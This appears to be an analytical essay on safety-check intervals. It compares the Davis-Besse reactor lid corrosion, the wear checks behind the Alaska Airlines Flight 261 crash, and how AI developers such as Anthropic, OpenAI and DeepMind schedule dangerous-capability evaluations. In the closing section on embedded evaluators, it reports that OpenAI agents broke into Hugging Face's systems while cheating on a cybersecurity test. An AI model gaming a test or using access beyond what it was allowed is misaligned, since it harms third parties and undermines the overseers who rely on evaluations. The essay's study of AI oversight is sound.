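| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year | The NRC considers approval but requires further analysis |
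| 1 in 100,000 a year or more | The NRC generally refuses |

The guide sets separate limits for large releases of radioactivity. These are the limits that matter for containment leak tests, since a leaky building does not make the fuel more likely to melt. Davis-Besse's estimated added risk was more than five times the level at which the NRC generally refuses requests, and it roughly doubled the plant's existing risk. Other NRC guidance, on relaxing a plant's operating rules, treats an added probability above 1 in 2,000,000 as unacceptable, and the seven-week figure was ten times that. NRC officials replied that the situation was temporary and that they had accepted much higher risks at other plants. They also denied having used the figure of 1 in 200,000, but GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support the denial.

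### What the deposits covered

In March 2002, with the reactor shut down, FirstEnergy removed about 900 pounds of boric acid crystals and powder from the lid. Three nozzles had cracked. The number of cracked nozzles and the extent of the cracking were about what NRC staff had predicted in the forecast on which the delay was based.

The forecast did not cover the lid. Acidic water leaking through the cracks had dissolved the carbon steel around a nozzle down to a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. GAO's consultants concluded that the NRC's estimate was too low mainly because it left out corrosion. Some of the acid had stayed wet beneath a dry crust and become more concentrated, whereas staff had assumed that escaping water would flash to steam and leave dry acid,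 which is harmless to steel.

Earlier inspections had little chance of finding this. Workers looked at the lid through eighteen openings, each five inches by seven. FirstEnergy had put off modifications that would have given a better view for more than a decade, largely to save money. During the refuelling shutdown of 2000, there was rust-coloured acid on the lid. The restart schedule limited how much workers could clean, and they left some of the acid in place, though the paperwork recorded the job as finished. The NRC's rules also let operators inspect the lid without removing the insulation above it, which hid some of the nozzles.

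Meanwhile the plant kept passing its leak-rate check, in which operators estimate how much water the reactor is losing from unidentified leaks. The limit was one gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit. A single check could not have revealed a leak that small, because the estimate could change from negative to positive from one day to the next.

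The trend in the leak rate was more informative than the fact that each result passed. Until mid-1998 the plant leaked about 0.06 gallons a minute or less. The rate then rose to as much as 0.8, mostly because of a faulty relief valve. After the valve was repaired in 1999, the rate settled between 0.15 and 0.25, at least two and a half times its earlier level. The NRC inspected the repair and called it effective because the rate was still far below the limit. Few people asked why it had not returned to its earlier level, since they were comparing it with the limit.

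There were also plainer signs, such as boric acid in the building's air coolers, which FirstEnergy cleaned out 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. The coolers had seldom needed this cleaning before 1998, but FirstEnergy came to treat it as routine maintenance. Filters on the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times, and rust particles turned up in them. According to Nuclear Engineering International, FirstEnergy conceded that its staff had noticed each of these problems but had seen "no collective significance" in them. The company doubted that the problems would have led anyone to the cavity in time. John Grobe, an NRC official, said that earlier detection would have prevented damage on that scale.

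A planner could also have found a worrying corrosion rate in a 1987 industry study, which concluded that concentrated boric acid could corrode up to four inches of steel a year at the temperatures on a reactor lid. At that rate, six inches would last eighteen months, less than the two years between refuellings at Davis-Besse. An internal NRC memo from 1994 relied instead on analyses in which corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the lid, and concluded that cracking was not a short-term problem. If the planner had taken four inches a year as the fastest plausible rate, the formula for the longest safe interval would not have allowed a full operating cycle without an inspection of the bare metal.

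### The dispute over why the NRC agreed

The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, issued a report on 30 December 2002. According to ENR, a construction trade magazine, he found that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about what an early shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. The commissioners rejected this within days. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Chairman Meserve (2003) replied that one of the five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

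GAO could not determine who was right. The NRC kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision, and it took a year to send FirstEnergy a written explanation, four pages of which dealt with its evaluation. In September 2001, NRC staff had judged that the plant met only one of five safety principles, and GAO found no analysis of how FirstEnergy's offer changed that judgment. GAO concluded that the process lacked credibility and that outsiders could not tell whether the decision had been reasonable. The NRC complained in its reply, NRC (2004), that the draft report was not balanced, and it rejected GAO's recommendation to write specific guidance for shutdown decisions.

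The inspector general's second inquiry, into the refuelling shutdown of 2000, met less resistance. Bell (2004) noted in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that NRC management, in its own memorandum, had described the agency's work during that shutdown as evidence of an "institutional failure". This seems the more important finding, because by late 2001 the cavity was years old and the best chance of catching it early had passed.

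### Why the longer delay was easier to defend

The whole-building test directly measures the outcome that matters, escaping air, whatever the cause. If a gasket perishes, or someone leaves a valve open where the test can detect it, more air escapes and the result worsens. A pass is therefore evidence even against faults that nobody has thought of. The equivalent at Davis-Besse would have been a measurement of the steel, but there was none. Inspectors had found no cavity earlier, but their inspections would have found none whether or not one existed, so the results did not support the delay.

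Other tests continued in both cases. Local tests could find nearly all the leaks that the whole-building test would have found, so doing the whole-building test less often reduced leak detection only slightly. At Davis-Besse, the leak-rate check, air coolers and filters could also reveal a leak, but the check's limit was forty times too high for this one, and the people who emptied the coolers were not looking for corrosion.

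The NRC estimated the risk of waiting in both cases, and the estimate for containments deserves more trust. It came from hundreds of reactor-years of actual tests, and it had room for error because leakage could be ten times worse without much effect on the public. For Davis-Besse, one official who knew the crack data thought it too sparse to support any probability and wanted the plant shut by the end of December. GAO's consultants thought that properly accounting for the uncertainty would have left the estimate with little value. The estimate also had no room for error, because it was over the limit even without accounting for corrosion.

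The seven-week delay probably changed little. The corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years, so the delay lengthened that period by about 3%. In 2004 the NRC made a preliminary and very uncertain estimate that the lid could have lasted another two to thirteen months from 16 February 2002. FirstEnergy's original date, 31 March, was about two weeks before the earliest failure date in that range. FirstEnergy spent about $640 million on repairs and replacement power over the two-year shutdown that followed, compared with about $60 million for an ordinary refuelling.

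## Alaska Airlines Flight 261: a wear check made rarer before the wear rate changed

Alaska Airlines measured wear in the part that failed on Flight 261 with a check designed for that purpose, whereas nobody at Davis-Besse measured the steel that the acid dissolved. The wear could only increase, but it sped up after the last check, and by then the airline was leaving about 9,550 flight hours between checks.

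On 31 January 2000 the aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas MD-83, was flying from Puerto Vallarta in Mexico to San Francisco and Seattle when its tailplane jammed during the climb. About two and a half hours into the flight the captain tried the trim motor again, the jam released, and the aircraft dived some 7,000 feet before the pilots regained control. Ten minutes later it dived again and crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people aboard.

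The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the threads of a nut in the plane's tail had worn thin and sheared off. *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (NTSB, 2003) attributes the wear to insufficient greasing. It also lists contributing factors, including the airline's decision to lengthen the intervals for greasing the nut and checking its wear, and the approval of both changes by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates U.S. airlines.

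### The nut and its limit

The MD-83's tailplane sits on hinges at the top of the fin, and the pilots or autopilot trim the aircraft by tilting it. In an assembly called a jackscrew, an electric motor turns a long steel screw through a nut held in the fin, which raises or lowers the tailplane's front edge. The nut is aluminium bronze, which is softer than the screw, so nearly all the wear occurs in the nut. The design came from the older DC-9, whose engineers had allowed for a broken screw and for the loss of 90% of the threads, but not for the loss of all the threads in the nut.

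Douglas, the original manufacturer, expected the jackscrew to last 30,000 flight hours and did not at first call for wear inspections. Within about a year of the DC-9's entry into service, airlines had reported six jackscrews wearing at 0.0056 to 0.0073 inch per 1,000 hours, instead of the roughly 0.001 inch Douglas had expected. Douglas hardened the screw and introduced the end-play check. In this check, mechanics pull the tailplane down with a threaded tool called a restraining fixture, and a dial gauge measures the end play, which is how far the screw shifts inside the nut. End play is 0.003 to 0.010 inch in a new assembly. If it exceeds 0.040 inch, the airline must replace the jackscrew.

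A Boeing engineer testified that nut threads with 0.040 inch of wear, the limit, could still carry ten times the maximum design load, and that threads with 0.080 inch of wear could carry five times that load. (Boeing had merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997.) The investigators assumed that the threads on Flight 261 had worn by a total of 0.133 inch when they gave way.

### How the intervals grew

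Alaska Airlines began flying the MD-80 series, which includes the MD-83, in 1984. Its intervals then changed as follows, with hours for the calendar intervals estimated from how much the fleet was flying:

| From | Greasing | End-play check |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 hours | 5,000 hours |
| 1987 | 500 hours | 5,000 hours |
| 1988 | 1,000 hours | 26 months (about 6,400 hours) |
| 1991 | 1,200 hours | 26 months |
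| 1994 | 1,600 hours | 26 months |
| 1996 | 8 months (about 2,550 hours) | 30 months (about 9,550 hours) |
| April 2000, after the crash | 650 hours | 2,000 hours |

Some of these increases were side effects of longer intervals between A checks, which are light routine inspections. From 1988 mechanics greased the jackscrew at every eighth A check, so the greasing interval also grew when the airline moved its A checks from every 125 hours to every 150 and then every 200. The investigators could not establish what evidence, if any, the airline had offered for the greasing intervals of 1988, 1991 and 1994.

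In 1996, to support a change to greasing every eight months, the airline showed its FAA inspector that the manufacturer now recommended greasing every 3,600 hours or 15 months, whichever came first. The inspector accepted the change. The manufacturer had earlier recommended greasing every 600 to 900 hours. The new recommendation came from an industry review led by an FAA chairman, which had lengthened the interval for a whole package of tasks, the C check, without analysing each task. The review did not consider the earlier figure, and Boeing's design engineers did not know about the new one.

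The end-play check was due at every second C check, so its interval also lengthened when the C-check interval did, and nobody considered it separately. A programme the FAA had authorised in 1995 let the airline lengthen its C-check interval by up to 10% without seeking approval. The 1996 extension was larger, so the airline prepared a case from the C-check records of five aircraft, out of a fleet of a little over 40, and looked for faults that mechanics had written up. It kept two greasing tasks at shorter intervals because of their history, neither of them on the jackscrew. The FAA approved the extension for the remaining tasks about a month later.

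The case for the longer interval probably did not include a wear trend. Airlines did not have to record end-play readings within the limits, and Alaska had not yet replaced a jackscrew on any of its MD-80s. So for this part, the airline was extrapolating from a series of passed checks, even though its mechanics had been reading a numerical measurement off a dial.

The change to calendar intervals also mattered because by 1996 the airline was flying each aircraft more hours per month. The interval grew by 15% in months, from 26 to 30, but by 49% in flight hours. The manufacturer recommended an end-play check every 30 months or 7,200 flight hours, whichever came first. Alaska set no limit in hours, although the nut wears with use, and its interval exceeded the recommended 7,200 hours by about a third.

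### The last check

The aircraft was five years old and had flown 17,699 hours when it entered the hangar in September 1997. On the 27th, a mechanic and an inspector measured an end play of 0.040 inch, which was at the limit, and planned to replace the nut. The mechanic had never seen so much wear, even on much older aircraft, and the inspector was concerned that the next check was two years away. Three days later, the lead mechanic on the night shift crossed out the plan because 0.040 inch was within limits, and ordered another check. The new check measured 0.033 inch five times in a row. The aircraft went back into service on 2 October.

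An airline spokesman later said in the Los Angeles Times' *Component of Doomed Plane Barely Met Standard* that even 0.040 inch was within the tolerances the manufacturer had set and the FAA had approved. He was right, but the tolerance tested whether the nut was fit to fly that day, and the airline also needed to know whether it would still be fit 9,550 hours later.

The second reading left a margin of 0.007 inch. At the expected wear of 0.001 inch per 1,000 hours, the nut would reach its limit after 7,000 hours, so the interval was too long for this nut even at the expected wear rate. The aircraft's own wear history was worse than expected. Investigators presumed an initial end play of 0.007 inch for a new jackscrew whose end play was unknown. If so, the end play had grown by 0.026 inch in 17,699 hours, or about 0.0015 inch per 1,000 hours. At that rate it would reach the limit in about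 4,800 hours, and under the pipe inspectors' rule of half the remaining life, another check would have been due after 2,400 hours.

The NTSB calculated an average wear rate of 0.012 inch per 1,000 hours between the last check and the crash, twelve times the expected rate. At that rate, a margin of 0.007 inch would last 583 hours. The underlying figures, 0.100 inch of wear in 8,885 hours, give a rate of 0.0113 inch per 1,000 hours, at which the margin would last about 620 hours. The next check was due around the end of March 2000, two months after the crash.

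Under the 5,000-hour interval of 1985, mechanics would have checked the nut in about January 1999, when the aircraft was already in the hangar for a C check. Under the manufacturer's 7,200-hour limit, they would have checked it in about August 1999. The investigators could not say when the fast wear began, so mechanics might have found little in January. In August they would very probably have found the nut far over its limit, because even a dry nut should not lose that much thread in the 1,700 hours left before the crash.

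### Why the old wear rate was a poor guide

This nut met two of the four conditions for waiting longer between checks, because its wear only increased and the check measured the part that would fail. It did not meet the other two, because the margin was no bigger than the measurement error and the wear rate depended on greasing, which the airline was changing.

Two checks of the same nut, three days apart, differed by 0.007 inch, which was the entire remaining margin. Five readings of 0.033 inch don't show which check was right, because the mechanics used the same tool and set-up each time and would have repeated any error. The investigators concluded that Alaska had made the tool, its only restraining fixture, in its own workshop. In several of their tests, other fixtures made by the airline gave readings that were too low by up to about 0.005 inch. Alaska replied that the fixture used in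 1997 was a Douglas tool, citing the mechanic's testimony. Nobody could test that fixture because it was no longer serviceable. Technique also affects the reading. After the crash, mechanics measured another Alaska jackscrew at about 0.052 inch with one torque wrench setting and 0.082 inch with a slightly lower one.

The investigators later analysed 3,174 end-play readings from 1,493 aircraft. The correlation between one reading and the next on the same aircraft was 0.55, and 0.42 for the following pair. These figures may understate the check's reliability, because the correlation will be low if most nuts are about equally worn. Comparing expected wear with measurement error is more useful. A greased nut should lose about 0.002 inch in 2,000 hours, which is less than the error from a badly made fixture, so two successive checks cannot show its wear rate. A dry nut would lose about ten times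 as much, which a check should detect.

The expected rate of 0.001 inch applied only to a greased nut. In laboratory tests, dry samples of the nut's metal wore roughly ten times as fast as greased ones. The investigators found no usable grease on the working part of the screw or inside the nut, and the nut's grease passage contained a dried, claylike residue. The mechanic who last greased the jackscrew, in September 1999, thought the job took about an hour, while Boeing allowed four and a half. The investigators concluded that this greasing, and probably earlier ones, had been missed or done badly.

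There had been warnings that this could happen. In 1984 McDonnell Douglas told airlines about three DC-9 jackscrews that had worn out in under 6,000 hours, and blamed poor greasing. In 1990 another passed its limit after 5,780 hours, having worn 0.0057 inch per 1,000 hours. The manufacturer then surveyed airlines and reported an average wear rate of 0.0013 inch per 1,000 hours for the MD-80. The interval formula requires the fastest plausible rate, but the investigators could find no figures for how much the rate varied between jackscrews. At the 1990 rate, a nut with 0.007 inch to spare would reach its limit in about 1,200 hours.

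Alaska was also changing the maintenance that had produced its past wear data. The manufacturer's survey, published in 1991, found that MD-80 operators greased their jackscrews every 804 hours on average. Alaska lengthened the interval between end-play checks in April 1996, and in July it lengthened its greasing interval to about 2,550 hours. Even a perfect record of past wear would have come from nuts that mechanics greased much more often. Either change alone might have been defensible, but Alaska made both within three months. An airline can check wear less often if frequent greasing keeps the wear slow, and it can grease less often if frequent checks will reveal a dry nut. At the end of 1997 Alaska also changed the type of grease, though investigators' tests found that the new grease did not cause the wear.

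Good evidence suggests that the longer greasing interval did not itself wear out the nut. Most of Alaska's MD-80s showed no excessive wear, so the investigators inferred that properly applied grease lasted the full eight months. According to the Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000), inspections after the crash found reportable problems on six of Alaska's 34 aircraft but on none of the 62 at US Airways, which greased at a similar interval. If the two fleets were equally at risk, the chance that all six problem aircraft would be Alaska's is about 1 in 700. The difference was probably in how well the airlines did the greasing.

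The longer interval made a bad greasing more dangerous. Suppose that grease lasts 2,550 hours and that mechanics do one greasing in ten badly. If they grease every 500 hours, the nut runs dry only after five bad greasings in a row, and the chance of that is 1 in 100,000 if the mistakes are independent. If they grease every 2,550 hours, a single mistake leaves the nut dry until the next greasing. Real mistakes are not independent, because a mechanic who misunderstands the job will get it wrong every time. The man who last greased this jackscrew had also greased one of the two others in Alaska's fleet that wore unusually fast. Frequent greasing therefore protects less than the calculation suggests, but it gives more people a chance to do the job properly. Three greasings were scheduled between the 1997 check and the crash, and there would have been seventeen at the 1987 interval.

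Boeing's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Submission* to the investigation attributes the crash to a lack of grease combined with the airline's extended interval between end-play checks. This is consistent with the evidence but omits the manufacturer's recommendation to grease every 3,600 hours. Alaska had used that recommendation to justify its own, shorter greasing interval.

### The new intervals

In February 2000 the FAA ordered airlines to grease these jackscrews and look for metal shavings at least every 650 hours, and to check the end play at least every 2,000 hours. In July it required them to report the end play readings, which gave the industry wear data from across the fleet. According to Defense Daily, the FAA also ordered repair shops to record end play during overhauls.

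The NTSB questioned whether a 2,000-hour interval was short enough. A Hawaiian Airlines DC-9 had reached 0.043 inch after only about 2,500 hours, apparently because abrasive grit had got into the jackscrew. The FAA answered that mechanics greasing the jackscrew would have at least two chances to notice metal debris before the next end-play check, and that a jackscrew worn past 0.080 inch could still carry its required load.

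The NTSB also recommended that the FAA review intervals on critical parts that airlines had extended without adequate engineering evidence. It wanted each interval to take account of the original designers' assumptions, be based on technical data, and leave a margin for missed or poorly done maintenance. Before extending an interval, an airline would have to submit an analysis of that particular task and get agreement from both its FAA inspector and the FAA's certification engineers. The FAA had already taken a similar step in February 2002, when it told its inspectors to ask for test data if an airline proposed a different grease for a critical system.

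The investigators wanted a jackscrew inspection interval that allowed for measurement error and unexpectedly fast wear, with at least two chances to catch a worn nut before it became dangerous. If the Hawaiian nut started at 0.007 inch, it wore at about 0.0144 inch per 1,000 hours. A nut that barely passed at 0.040 inch and then wore at that rate would measure about 0.069 inch at the next 2,000-hour check and 0.098 inch at the one after. By that second check, it would be just past about 0.095 inch, the point beyond which the investigators calculated that the load on the threads shifts and the wear rate changes sharply. Under Alaska's old interval, the same nut would have lost all its threads before anyone measured it again.

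## How AI developers set and changed their evaluation intervals

Alaska Airlines scheduled its wear checks in months, although the nut wore with hours of flight. AI developers must similarly choose whether to schedule tests by time or by model progress, because a model advances with training and better tools and not simply with time. In September 2023, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment on catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2023). The company promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and also every three months. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, and is a rough measure of how far a model has advanced. Thirteen months later, Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval to six months.

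### A sixfold buffer for a fourfold interval

Version 1.0 divided models into AI Safety Levels. A model belonged at level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example with a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to strengthen its security before training such a model, and to pause training if the security was not ready. Anthropic therefore needed to know that a model was approaching level 3 before the model reached it.

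That is hard to arrange, because developers train models in large steps and a serious test takes time. Evaluators may have to fine-tune the model before they can see what it can do. To avoid overshooting, Anthropic set its tests to give a warning somewhat below the level that worried it. It aimed for a safety buffer, a margin set so that a model cannot cross a threshold before the next scheduled evaluation. Effective compute would have to grow sixfold between the first warning and the threshold.

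Suppose a model triggers the warning at 100 units of effective compute and reaches the threshold at 600. A test at 99 units does not trigger the warning. The next test is due at 396 units, and it does trigger the warning. Training can continue while the evaluators finish their work, as long as effective compute grows by no more than another 50%.

This is the interval formula with multiplication in place of addition. The sixfold buffer covers a fourfold interval and leaves a factor of 1.5 for the response. Converting these factors into time requires a growth rate. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It attributed a factor of 4.2 to more computation, 2.8 to better algorithms and, by an informal estimate, 3 to improvements after the main training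 run, such as fine-tuning.

If effective compute grows 35-fold a year, it rises fourfold in a little under five months and sixfold in six months, which leaves about six weeks between the two to respond. At that pace, the three-month rule would trigger a test first, when effective compute had grown 2.4 times and about three months of buffer remained. If progress sped up to 1,000-fold a year, which Anthropic later used as its mark of dramatic acceleration, the fourfold rule would require a test about every ten weeks. An interval based on the amount of progress shortens automatically when progress speeds up, provided the developer can measure it.

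The weakest part of the scheme was the factor of six. To place a warning at one sixth of the threshold's effective compute, evaluators must know how a model with that much effective compute would perform on their tests. They can't learn this from a pass, so they need a reliable curve relating performance to effective compute for the dangerous ability itself, which no model yet has.

In 2023, Anthropic planned what it would do if a model turned out to have passed the next safety level during training. It would lock down access to the model's parameters, investigate, and change the policy, perhaps by testing more often. It also expected that more dangerous models, at higher safety levels, might need more frequent tests, such as one at every doubling of effective compute.

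### From three months to six

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 15 October 2024. It still required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, but allowed six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods to accumulate before one was due. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure of them.

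Anthropic (2026) reports on its page of policy updates that, when it reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that its latest round of evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Its teams had used the extra days to improve their elicitation. The company lengthened the interval to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". It added in the policy's changelog that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive tests and better methods.

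Being three days late is a poor reason to double an interval, since a week's grace period would have solved the problem. The complaint that frequent testing crowds out other work is more persuasive, because a deep round of testing takes a long time and the tests needed improvement. The review found that some had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Running those tests more often would have repeated the omission. A longer interval could leave time to fix the tests and so reduce the risk of hidden failures, but it would also increase exposure to sudden ones.

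Anthropic might have had most of the benefit of a longer interval by keeping simple tests quarterly and moving only the full round to every six months. Version 1.0 already allowed it to run simple tests first and continue to harder ones only if the simple ones showed warning signs. Version 2 separated a quick preliminary assessment from the comprehensive one, but Anthropic promised the quick one only "as needed".

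More seriously, Anthropic had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. It had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", but thought that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Version 2.0 replaced the fixed buffer with a requirement for informal forecasts of how far results might improve before the next round.

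Anthropic's stated reason for the longer interval was the quality of the tests. Its models were also far enough from the thresholds to make the longer interval tolerable, since Anthropic still considered level 2 safeguards sufficient for all of them. The trend played the smallest part in the justification and had the least support. Anthropic assumed that improvement would stay smooth, which the next section examines, but it gave no estimate of the fastest plausible rate and no calculation deriving six months from a margin.

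Such a calculation would have shown that a sixfold buffer was too small for a six-month interval. At 35-fold a year, effective compute grows 5.9 times in six months, which would use up nearly all of the buffer before anyone had begun to respond. Version 2.2 gives evaluators about a month to finish testing and reach a decision, by which time the growth would be about eightfold. The fourfold rule would not have triggered earlier testing, because in version 2.2 Anthropic measured effective compute before fine-tuning, and at the estimated rates that would take nearly seven months to grow fourfold.

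These rates are averages for the leading models over several years, and one of the three factors is a guess. Anthropic's models might have been advancing more slowly in the areas that mattered. But by the company's own figures, the new interval needed a bigger buffer than the old one, and Anthropic had just stopped specifying any buffer.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could still order a full assessment at any time. If a model came out just below a threshold, the officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. This limit resembles the shorter inspection intervals that the airline had to follow for damaged engine vanes, but the officer could choose whether to impose it.

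In its 2024 review, Anthropic judged that its lapses had posed minimal risk, but it relied partly on results from tests it had found inadequate. It considered substantial under-elicitation unlikely and may well have been right. Still, the case for a longer interval would have been stronger if Anthropic had improved the tests first.

### Risk Reports and the loss of a measurable margin

An operator cannot base a testing interval on a model's distance from a threshold if it can no longer measure that distance. By early 2026, the distance to one threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, had become very hard to judge. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out with confidence was increasingly difficult and took more subjective assessments than it liked.

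Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. It has revised the text four times since, most recently with version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report sets out the abilities, safeguards and remaining risk of its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between reports if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also do so if it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automated AI research, in which case it has 30 days to publish.

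| Version | Change that requires a new assessment | Calendar rule | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training | Every 3 months | Sixfold |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | Fourfold rise in effective compute | After 6 months of accumulated improvements | None fixed; informal forecasts |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Public release of a significantly more capable model, or a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | None fixed |

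Unlike the earlier rows, which governed tests, the last row describes a schedule for publishing. Anthropic still tests new models and reports the results in their system cards, but its policy no longer ties those tests to a measured amount of progress. The 30-day limit starts when Anthropic concludes that an internal model is significantly riskier, not when it starts using the model. If staff take two months to reach that conclusion, the public may wait three months for the analysis.

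In version 3.4, Anthropic also let a Risk Report describe its models as they were up to 30 days before publication. The information in the latest report can therefore be about seven months old just before the next one appears. The reason was much the same as in 2024. The company wanted the reports to be more thorough than system cards, and last-minute changes made that harder.

One of the new thresholds is based on a trend. Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if, among other conditions, it observes or expects progress at double the fastest rate it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. The company gives the example of a baseline of ninefold growth a year, which would become 81-fold. At that pace, progress would be ninefold in six months, so a year of progress at the baseline rate could occur between two Risk Reports. Because the definition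 includes expected progress, Anthropic could act before the doubling appeared in its data, but that decision would depend heavily on its forecast.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning goals at odds with what Anthropic intended. The argument relies partly on experience with earlier models, which extends the argument from passes to a new version. The report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". In 2024, Anthropic had cited smooth improvement as the reason the missing buffer did not matter much.

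The expected response to a bad result has changed too. Under version 1.0, Anthropic would pause training if a model outgrew its safeguards. Under version 3.4, it commits to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead over its competitors, though it says it would strongly consider a pause in others. An early warning is less useful if the company may continue anyway. Anthropic has since shown that it will sometimes stop without being obliged to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. While the pause lasts, public releases will prompt fewer analyses, and more will depend on what Anthropic concludes about its internal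 models.

### Other companies' intervals and triggers

OpenAI started with a stricter threshold than Anthropic's. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, committed it to testing as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. If effective compute grew 35-fold a year, OpenAI's rule would require a test every ten weeks, Anthropic's fourfold rule every twenty and DeepMind's sixfold rule every twenty-six. A sixfold interval would use up a buffer the size of Anthropic's, so DeepMind needed either a larger buffer or for its three-month rule to trigger a test first.

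Both companies later dropped their numerical intervals. DeepMind's February 2025 revision provides for regular tests of its most powerful models and of any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. OpenAI's April 2025 revision applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover. Examples include every new frontier model OpenAI plans to release, major internal agents, and changes such as letting customers fine-tune a model.

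Triggers like these have advantages. A new tool can suddenly change what a model can do, and a company that waits for the next quarterly test will find out late. A quarterly test of an unchanged model, meanwhile, mostly measures chance. But a trigger without a number is hard to check. Anthropic could discover that it had been three days late because it had a deadline, whereas a test due when capabilities increase exceptionally has no clear date from which to measure a delay.

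Two companies set their evaluation intervals in calendar time. In 2024 Naver, the South Korean internet company, planned to run evaluations every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 uses simpler tests, called leading indicators, to decide when a model needs a deeper assessment. The company runs these tests during and after training, before deployment, and then at least every six months, and assesses the model further if they show frontier-level abilities. This is a sensible way to avoid the crowding-out that Anthropic complained of, although it fails if the indicators do not detect a dangerous ability.

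The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines the two approaches. Its signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 1.2 asks them to run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, based on factors such as time, training computation, stage of development or access to tools. They must make a full risk assessment before they put a model on the European market, and another if something undermines the first.

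Measure 7.6 gives examples of what might undermine it, such as further training, new tools, a serious incident or a discovery that casts doubt on the original tests. The measure also requires a company to update its report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it is at least as safe as a comparable model already assessed. The exemption for unchanged models is reasonable because the company must still reassess them after an undermining event, such as a new attack that defeats their safeguards.

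California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets intervals for disclosure but lets developers decide how often to test. Large developers must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. A developer can therefore legally wait longer, even with a mediocre argument for doing so, depending on what the state accepts as reasonable.

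In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, published scores for twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other hazardous industries. The highest score was 35%. SaferAI objected, among other things, that some testing schedules depend on the developer noticing a jump in capability. A developer often needs a test to notice such a jump. Training computation gives some independent warning, but better prompting or a new software tool can raise a model's abilities without any additional training. If the schedule also requires a test at least every six months, a missed change leaves the model untested for six months at most. Under triggers alone, the model could go untested until some later change is too big to miss.

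### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders have little means of checking a developer's own decision about whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow the advance of their models, and proposed that they start by letting independent evaluators work inside the companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators there "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed an accord at the White House that also committed them to independent outside review.

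Checking the companies' honesty is not the only reason for this. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally long before releasing it, so a test tied to release can come too late even if the company keeps strictly to its schedule.

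Anthropic moved first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as its initial embedded evaluator. The choice drew an immediate objection. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also paying for the work directly.

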